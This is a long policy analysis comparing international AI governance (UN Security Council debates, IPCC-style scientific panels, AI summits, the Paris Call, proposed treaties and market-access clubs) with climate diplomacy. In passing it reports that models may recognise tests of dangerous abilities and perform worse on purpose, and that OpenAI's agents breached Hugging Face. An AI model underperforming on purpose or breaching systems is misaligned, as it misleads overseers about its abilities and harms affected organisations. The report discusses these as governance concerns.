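With six groups and three articles, the study averaged only about 63 people per combination, so the results for single groups are less certain than the overall pattern. It measured emotions after one article, not votes or lasting support for a policy. American opinion in 2010 may also be a poor guide to opinion in other countries or about AI, an issue on which party loyalties are less settled than on climate change.

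Zhang and Dafoe (2019) came closer to testing an arms-race frame for AI in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, using a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. All participants in the experiment first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then also read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that people should use AI for the good of all humanity. The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

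On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. The messages did little to change their views, although those who read about the risk of war favoured cooperation over military investment more clearly. An appeal to national rivalry did not significantly raise support for military spending. Because even the comparison group had read about an arms race, the experiment could not isolate the effect of reading about one. It also did not mention terrorists or criminals.

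In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Reading warnings that AI threatens humanity's survival made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This answers one objection to alarming language, at least for individual readers. But a diplomatic meeting has a fixed agenda, so time spent on catastrophe may still leave less for poorer countries' concerns.

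No experiment appears to have compared a national security message about AI with one about health or ordinary consumer safety, as Myers and colleagues did for climate change. The claim that calling AI a security threat will build public support for cooperation is therefore untested, and the climate evidence points mildly against it.

### Attention and action

Security warnings have coincided with a great deal of attention to AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI and the climate crisis as two of three existential threats. It is impossible to say how much of this attention came from the Council's meetings, since new models and the summer's breaches would have drawn attention anyway.

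The Council has not acted on the warnings. On 24 November, two months after the September meeting, Guterres told members that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for checking its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Altman and Amodei had requested much the same standards and tests. Guterres also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

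The Council issued its first statement on climate change more than four years after its first debate on the subject. It is not yet slower on AI, since by November 2026 three years and four months had passed since its first AI meeting. But a similar pace would be of little use against open-weight models that catch up with closed ones within months. The Council also adopted no general resolution on climate change in the decade after its climate statement.

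The Center on International Cooperation sees another benefit in the debates. Ideas that states keep repeating, such as "meaningful human control" over weapons, can gradually become part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. This is possible, but speeches are weak evidence of a rule if armed forces act differently, and a state that consistently objects while a rule is forming is usually not bound by it. The United States currently objects to global governance of AI.

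The Center also recommends changes that would not need a new Council body, such as regular briefings on AI and closer attention to it in reports on particular conflicts. Members might accept these changes more easily than limits on military AI. The proposals resemble the adviser in Somalia and the resolution on Lake Chad, the most practical results of the climate debates. They could help peacekeepers, but they would not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model.

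Governments have taken stronger action on AI outside the Council. In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's models, and on 25 September the United States and China announced their incident channel. The Times of Israel reported that the two countries had discussed a notification system before the Council met, so the meeting is very unlikely to have led to the channel. Treating AI as a security matter has so far produced action where one government could act alone or two rivals could bargain, but only attention in the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

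## Scientific panels on AI modelled on the IPCC

Diplomats who hear warnings about AI often cannot check them, because most governments lack the staff to assess a frontier model. Governments had a similar problem with climate science in the 1980s and created the IPCC to address it. Since 2023 scientists, company heads and the UN have tried to create an equivalent for AI. They have all copied the IPCC's way of assessing research without its rule that governments must approve the result.

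### How the IPCC works

An IPCC report goes through five main steps:

1. Member governments decide which reports they want and agree on an outline for each.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments selects the authors.
3. The authors assess published research, most of it peer-reviewed, without doing new research for the report. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.
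4. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second.
5. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend to make sure that each sentence still matches the full report.

Representatives of 195 countries take part in the last step of an IPCC report, the sentence-by-sentence approval of its summary, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. A government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily disown the findings later. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) observes that countries usually don't question the approved summaries in the UN climate talks. Negotiators can therefore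 discuss who should cut emissions and who should pay without first having to agree that the planet is warming.

Reaching agreement in the IPCC takes a lot of work. A typical assessment cycle lasts five to seven years. The sixth ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and produced around 8,000 pages.

Line-by-line approval also leads to cautious wording. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from the oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence about human influence on the climate. The governments settled on saying that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" influence. In 2021 they approved a summary that called human warming of the climate unequivocal. The evidence had become much stronger in those 26 years, so politics explains only part of the change.

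### Three versions for AI

In October 2023, two weeks before the first international summit on AI safety, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the panel's design. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was one of the proposal's seven authors.

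Their panel would regularly evaluate what AI could do, estimate when it would reach further milestones, and help develop measures where none existed. It would protect trade secrets so that companies would share detailed information, and it would have no power to regulate or make policy. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to run it, not diplomats. They admired the IPCC for avoiding conflicts of interest by doing no primary research and proposing no policies, but overlooked how much of its authority comes from diplomats. Amodei and Suleyman also ran companies that the panel would have assessed.

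Nobody founded this panel, but the British government, supported by 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report at the summit. Yoshua Bengio leads the report, which the UK AI Security Institute has supported. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts of the interim report, but Bengio had full editorial control. Representatives who disagreed could record a dissent, and Ireland's did, calling the report's general tone "excessively negative". In the IPCC, by contrast, an objecting government can hold up a sentence until everyone accepts a new one. Bengio's report therefore keeps the scientists' own wording, but governments that only commented on drafts are not committed to it.

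The third body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They came from a field of more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

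When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the result as 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese experts.

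The panel first met in March and published its first findings on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the panel had been deliberately cautious about what to include, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

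| Body | Who appoints the scientists | Who approves the text | How often it reports | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau elected by governments | Governments, by consensus | Every five to seven years | No |
| Panel proposed in 2023 | Not settled | Not settled | "Regularly" | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair | The chair | About once a year | No |
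| UN panel | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's advice | The panel's members | Once a year, plus briefs on single topics | No |

The ban on recommending policy is hard to apply strictly. The UN panel's report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That is close to advice, and it favours the organisation that created the panel. This somewhat supports the American complaint of overreach, though the report also lists many venues outside the UN.

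The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot examine a large part of what governments mean by national security. It can study threats from terrorists and criminals, but has reached only a tentative view of the worst case, a deliberate pandemic. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the danger is and when it could lead to such a pandemic.

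### Can a panel keep up with AI?

An IPCC cycle would be far too slow for AI. The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long in one year and more than a thousand times as long in six. The trend may well end sooner, but even a much slower one would make a six-year-old assessment useless as a guide to current models.

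Yearly reports reduce this problem but do not remove it. The panel finished its first report just before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The report's broader findings held up better than a list of current models would have. The panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions. It also warned that developers cannot withdraw an open model once they have released it. A panel may therefore do more good by explaining how such dangers arise than by describing the latest systems.

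AI could also speed up a panel's work by searching and summarising research. But Buck and colleagues, who examine how the IPCC itself might use such tools, argue that much of an assessment's value lies in the discussions through which scientists and governments reach a shared view. Drafting the text faster with AI would not shorten those discussions by much. Interest groups could also use AI to produce rival reports from the same research.

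Access to evidence may be a greater obstacle than speed. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air whether or not oil companies cooperate, but AI researchers often need a developer's permission to study a closed model in depth. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

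Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that could remove sensitive details from company data before passing it on. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes an industry advisory council and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Both ideas could bring in better information, but companies could still withhold their most damaging results. A scientific panel has no power to require disclosure, but governments could close this gap by requiring it in national law.

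Scientists also lack a measure of AI risk as widely accepted as global temperature is for warming. Test scores measure ability rather than danger, and they go out of date quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Once every leading model scores close to 100 percent, a test no longer shows which is most capable. Models may also have memorised the answers, or may recognise a test of dangerous abilities and perform worse on purpose.

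A panel on AI could work without one overall measure. The United Nations report favours tests that make a model act in a realistic environment, like the simulated company network that the British institute uses to measure hacking. Such tests, if repeated often enough, could show whether a particular danger was growing. Climate science also needs more than temperature, because governments cannot work out from a global average how many crops will fail or how high to build a sea wall.

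### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Better measurements would not settle which risks deserve attention. The Philippine Daily Inquirer commentary, by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that governments compete to define the risks of AI. According to the commentary, when Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, their companies become both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. It also says that Europe's emphasis on ethics draws on its experience of regulating data, and that China challenges Western dominance by calling AI safety a global public good.

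The 2025 description of the United States no longer fits its government well, because Trump and his science adviser have since rejected global governance of AI. But the argument explains why a panel's choice of topics is political even when its scientists are impartial. The scholar considers a unified framework for AI risks neither achievable nor necessary, and would let countries try different ways of governing AI and compare the results. This could work for problems that stay within a country, but less well for open-weight models, whose effects cross borders before anyone has compared results.

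The UN panel avoided choosing one definition by covering seven fields, from AI science to child safety. Its report describes errors in machine translation from Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia. In one case the software translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". For a clinic in the region, such errors may be a more pressing danger than losing control of advanced AI, and a panel limited to frontier risks would probably never mention them.

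Pouget and colleagues warned that a broad report takes longer to produce and creates more opportunities for disputes, while a narrow one puts off countries that mainly worry about missing the benefits of AI. They therefore recommended a broad UN report and a separate yearly report on advanced AI.

That is roughly the current arrangement, but the two reports are less separate than they look. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the 2026 edition of that report for several of its main claims, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

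Some critics oppose creating such a panel at all. After the 2023 summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The article repeats complaints that the IPCC exaggerates dangers, discourages dissent and lets governments fill author teams with scientists who share their views. It calls the IPCC's assessments "supposedly authoritative" and warns that an AI panel might one day approve models before companies could sell them.

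Some critics think the IPCC is too gloomy, while others, Pouget and colleagues report, accuse it of making overly optimistic predictions in pursuit of compromise. Neither complaint settles which way the IPCC leans, but both identify a real risk that a consensus text will hide disagreement.

An AI panel could reduce this risk by publishing dissents, as Bengio's report did, or by presenting every credible position, as Morse and colleagues suggest. The fear of premarket approval looks weaker, because the 2023 proposal ruled out regulatory powers and neither existing body has any. A government could still use a panel's findings to justify such a rule, but its own legislature would have to adopt it.

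### Could governments ignore the panel?

Carnegie's researchers had the opposite worry, that a panel of scientists alone would have too little political influence. They wanted the UN to involve governments in writing its report, much as the IPCC does. They also considered a looser model, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, whose member governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the reports. They thought this worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit, neither of which is true of AI.

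In April 2025, Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed a compromise between speed and political support. Scientists would write a yearly report, and a council of 40 states would approve it by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Any member could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would also take two-thirds. If all 40 voted, it would take 14 governments to block a report, whereas a single determined government can cause a long delay in the IPCC.

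The General Assembly rejected this kind of control. Governments approved the UN panel's members but not its report, which is close to the radiation committee's model. This helped the panel publish less than four months after its first meeting and kept governments from weakening the text, but it also means that no government has accepted any of the report. At the launch, Guterres urged governments, "Do not wait", but he cannot commit them to the findings.

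It is too early to know whether the critics were right. The panel published its report less than a week before governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its next annual report will go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. By then governments will have had time to use the first report in laws or negotiations, if they choose to.

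### Did agreement on climate science lead to action?

The IPCC's reports have often come shortly before treaties. Its first assessment appeared in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention, and its second in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol. The fifth, completed in 2014, preceded the Paris Agreement by a year. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

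This does not prove that the IPCC failed, because nobody can know whether emissions would have risen further without it. But agreement on the science did not remove the incentive to free ride. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding necessary for progress on problems such as climate change, but not a guarantee of cooperation.

Governments may not need a scientific panel's findings before they agree to limits on AI. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and tightened its initial limits as the evidence improved. Governments facing the evidence dilemma on AI could likewise make early commitments and use a panel's findings to revise them.

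Approving a report does not bind governments for long. In October 2018 they approved an IPCC report on warming of 1.5 degrees. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it. In January 2026 the United States went much further and ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC. An AI panel that required line-by-line government approval would therefore have had trouble holding the United States to its findings, and might have lost years trying.

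The American position matters more for AI than for climate, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. If the US government ignores the panel, agreement among the other members will do little to restrain frontier development. A panel could still influence Washington indirectly, by giving American legislators, courts and insurers an assessment that no company wrote.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that scientific findings could also make cooperation easier by locating a danger point. The UN panel cannot yet locate one for AI. It also reports that there are no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems.

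Countries without frontier developers may have the most to gain from the panel for now. The United Nations report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their governments cannot make OpenAI or Z.ai more careful, but even without the United States' agreement, they can use an independent assessment to decide which hospital systems to protect first or whether a translation tool is safe for a clinic.

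## Climate treaties as models for AI summits, conventions and trade measures

Governments that wanted limits on pollution negotiated treaties, because a scientific panel cannot oblige a government to act. The results have depended heavily on the treaties' design. Proposals for AI borrow from the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### Kyoto: binding targets for rich countries

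The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets, because rich countries had caused most of the warming and could best afford the cuts.

In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Perlo (2025) explains in *After Paris* that American politicians feared losing ground to China if it could keep fuelling its growth with coal. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, so for most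 of the protocol's life neither of the two largest emitters had a binding target.

Perlo writes that many countries missed their Kyoto Protocol targets. All 36 countries that stayed in for the whole first period formally complied, but nine did so only by buying emission credits from others. Russia and its neighbours met their targets easily because much of their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Canada was far above its limit and left. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. In the second period, from 2013 to 2020, the countries with targets produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions, and the amendment that set those targets took effect on the period's last day.

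An AI treaty that divided countries in the same way would probably fail for the same reason. China still claims developing-country status, so Kyoto's rule would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3. The US House of Representatives voted unanimously in 2023 for a bill rejecting China's claim, as Perlo notes, and the Senate would be unlikely to accept an exemption for AI that it opposed for greenhouse gas emissions. A treaty could avoid this by tying duties to what a country's developers can build instead of to its income.

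### Paris: targets that countries choose themselves

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement avoided another fight over who should have targets. Every country must submit a pledge, replace it every five years with a more ambitious one, and report on its progress. Countries have no legal duty to meet their pledges and face no penalty for missing them, and almost every country joined.

The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates where countries are actually heading. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the figures from the latest report, published in October 2026:

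| What countries do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue their current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges and then make similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their longer-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

To exceed 1.5°C of warming by as little as possible, the world would have to cut its emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 percent, a quarter to a third of what is necessary.

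The outlook has worsened since 2025, when UNEP expected the pledges to limit warming to between 2.3 and 2.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* cites a co-author of the new report, who attributes the change to the American withdrawal from the agreement and higher estimates of past emissions. UNEP no longer counts the American pledge. Under President Joe Biden, the United States had promised to cut its emissions to 61 percent below their 2005 level by 2035. The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that the country had achieved a 17 percent cut when his successor abandoned the target.

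Countries that stay in the agreement can also choose targets that require little effort. According to The Nation, Russia and Turkey submitted pledges that appeared weaker than their existing policies, and analysts thought China would easily meet its target of a 7 percent cut by 2035. Many countries also missed the September 2025 deadline for new pledges; only about 60 had submitted or announced one by then.

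AI companies' safety frameworks have much in common with these pledges. Each company decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous, what it will do when a model has them, and when to revise its rules. This makes it easy to get companies to take part. But a company under pressure from a competitor can lower its standard, and outsiders have a harder time checking its conduct than estimating a country's emissions.

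### Montreal: a phase-out, a fund and trade limits

Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first they agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later they agreed to end it almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

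Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries binding duties, but it also gave them more time and paid for their extra costs. In 1990 its members created a fund with a budget of $160 million for the first three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. Both had joined by the end of 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it expensive for countries to stay out. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol therefore lost suppliers and customers, and lost more with each new member. The limits also removed the incentive to move CFC production to countries that didn't restrict it.

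Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and profit from selling them. The American government also estimated that the benefits to its own citizens, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the cost of cutting CFCs even if no other country acted. Fossil fuels had many more producers and, in the 1990s, no cheap replacement.

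In some respects AI is closer to CFCs than to fossil fuels. Chesterman observes that a few firms in a few countries control computing power, cloud services and frontier model development. American export limits on advanced chips show that a government can restrict access to some of these inputs. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for testing and secure storage in countries that cannot afford them, which matters if everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

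But AI has no equivalent of a safer coolant. AISI sees models' hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of better programming skill, so a developer cannot simply replace the hacking ability and sell the same product. Trade limits would also be harder to enforce, because customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators but not the download of a model's weights.

### What the AI summits have promised

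Each COP brings together the members of an existing climate treaty, with a permanent secretariat and an agenda that continues from year to year. The AI summits are not held under a treaty, and each host chooses the theme, which may change from one summit to the next.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Joint study of frontier risks; a scientific report | Two full editions of the report |
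| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | Work on common thresholds for severe risks; a network of safety institutes | The network, but no common thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, including China but not the US or Britain | Wider access to AI; studies of its effects on energy and jobs | Some joint projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary work on spreading AI's benefits | No binding limits |

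Governments have kept their summit promises to share information better than their promises about limits. The clearest case is the commitment they made in Seoul. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) records that governments agreed there to develop common thresholds for severe risks. The Paris summit ended nine months later without any such thresholds.

Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they set themselves. Some missed the deadline. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of the sixteen. It did not necessarily break its promise by publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, because it decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

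By the time of the Paris summit, attention had moved from safety to investment. Chesterman notes that the American and British safety institutes, the best known of those founded after Bletchley, were both renamed, and that many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on work. These may be useful, but they do not restrain anyone developing a dangerous model.

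News reports, including *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025), often say that 61 countries signed the Paris statement. That count probably includes three international bodies, because the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 58 states followed by UNESCO, the UN and the European Commission.

The United States and Britain had almost opposite reasons for refusing to sign. Jackson reports that Vice President JD Vance complained of excessive European regulation and was reluctant to cooperate with China. A British spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard. Stronger security provisions might have persuaded Britain to sign, but they would not have addressed Vance's objections.

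Perlo contrasts the AI summits with the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995. Scientists did not yet have a strong consensus that humans were changing the climate, but governments decided that their existing commitments were inadequate and began the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol two years later. None of the four AI summits has started negotiations on binding limits. The comparison is a little unfair, because the governments in Berlin already had a climate convention to build on.

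The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland wants to use it to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes could make it harder for each new host to start over. The summit's two priorities are prosperity and trustworthy AI, and the published plans do not mention a treaty. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

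### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the day the COP31 climate conference opened in Turkey, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting on AI safety that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories announced by the Canadian government. They include six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups.

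OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting. Japan is not on the Canadian list of signatories, although some news reports count it as one. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

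The companies promised to allow some independent testing, to warn others of serious incidents and to shut down systems that malfunction. The signatories will also develop a common method of assessing risks and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau does not object to the contents but expects the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have failed before.

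The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* adds that the declaration names no international authority that could order a company to stop a model. The Paris climate agreement has no penalties either, but it has deadlines, reporting rules and nearly universal membership. One advantage of the AI declaration over the Paris agreement is that some of the companies causing the risk signed it. If they publish comparable results on schedule, the declaration will have achieved more than most of the summit texts.

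### A framework convention for AI

Some researchers want an AI treaty modelled on the 1992 climate convention. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. Members would hold their own Conference of the Parties and negotiate specific duties in separate protocols.

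The proposal lists nine possible protocols. Three deal with the benefits of AI, and would cover access to it, its use for global public goods and the sharing of its economic gains. Four others would cover public safety, concentration of power, AI that manipulates people, and military AI. The last two concern how humanity should make decisions about future AI, including systems that might be conscious.

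CIGI's researchers would start with public safety, meaning weapons and loss of control. Their draft protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

1. Negligible risk. Countries regulate these systems as they like.
2. Manageable risk. Developers and users need a licence that meets common international standards, including outside safety tests and protection against theft of the weights.
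3. Tolerable risk. Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run these systems, so that companies and countries do not race each other.
4. Unacceptable risk. Nobody may develop these systems until adequate safeguards exist.

A political council would set the boundaries between tiers, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Each member would have to enforce the rules on its territory and cooperate with inspections.

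The hardest practical problem is deciding which tier a model belongs in. The proposal cites the nuclear industry, where regulators typically require the chance of severe reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Where scientists disagree, regulators would rely on the most cautious credible estimates. This would encourage developers to measure risk better, but it could also move many commercial models into the joint laboratory. American and Chinese companies would have a great deal to lose, and their governments would have to give up control of technology they consider vital to national power.

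Critics also object that framework treaties take too long. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the first period with binding targets did not begin until 2008. Perlo points out that it took 21 COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, whose central promises are not binding. In AI, by contrast, an open-weight model can match a closed one within months.

The ozone negotiations show that a framework convention does not have to be slow. The Vienna Convention, signed in 1985, contained few specific duties, but the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and took effect at the start of 1989. The protocol came quickly because the largest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes and their governments expected to gain from acting. The cost of cutting emissions delayed action on climate change more than the form of the treaty did.

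Governments can also agree on a treaty quickly when it requires little of them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, negotiated a framework convention on AI in about two years and opened it for signature in September 2024. But according to Cass-Beggs and colleagues, each country can decide how the convention applies to private companies, which build most frontier models.

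To save time, CIGI's researchers suggest that a core group of countries adopt the safety protocol first and leave more contentious subjects for later. They still call reaching agreement in time "extremely challenging". Perlo thinks governments should draft texts now, before the risks are fully understood, so that they have something to sign if a crisis makes them willing. That would shorten the drafting but would not settle who bears the cost.

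### How a climate club works

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. A country would then join if the tariff hurt it more than the carbon price did.

Nordhaus tested this in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, with carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, only clubs that made minimal emissions cuts were stable, because each member did better by free riding. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100, participation was still far from complete even with a 10 percent tariff.

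The difference arises because the cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price. Suppose the cost of avoiding another tonne of emissions rises steadily as a country avoids more. If the carbon price doubles, the country avoids twice as many tonnes at twice the average cost, so its total cost quadruples. Raising the price from $25 to $100 makes membership sixteen times as expensive, but the tariff on outsiders stays the same. A club can therefore use a mild penalty to enforce cheap commitments, but not expensive ones.

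Nordhaus also assumed that countries would change trade law to forbid retaliation against the tariff. In reality, an outsider such as the United States could retaliate with its own tariffs, and a club without the largest economies might give in first.

The European Union has tried a narrower measure than Nordhaus's tariff. Since January 2026, it has required importers of a few goods, including steel, cement and aluminium, to pay for the emissions from making them. This removes an advantage that foreign producers would otherwise have, but it does not punish a country's whole economy for staying out. It puts less pressure on governments but is easier to defend as fair.

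### Could a club bind the United States and China?

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to use their markets in a similar way for AI. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies tested their models before release and submitted to independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on red lines before the Geneva summit.

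The idea has some political support. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, called on UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and help verify them. It would also convene governments when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. Only three of the countries known to have signed that statement (Canada, Finland and Norway) also signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. Closing a market to a popular product would be much harder than endorsing a general appeal.

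The market-access plan differs from Nordhaus's club because its condition applies to companies, not their governments. OpenAI could accept an audit to sell in India and Europe even if the US government rejected the plan, so the middle powers would not need Trump's signature or a Senate vote. An American company that had already paid for the tests might even prefer a national rule that made its competitors do the same.

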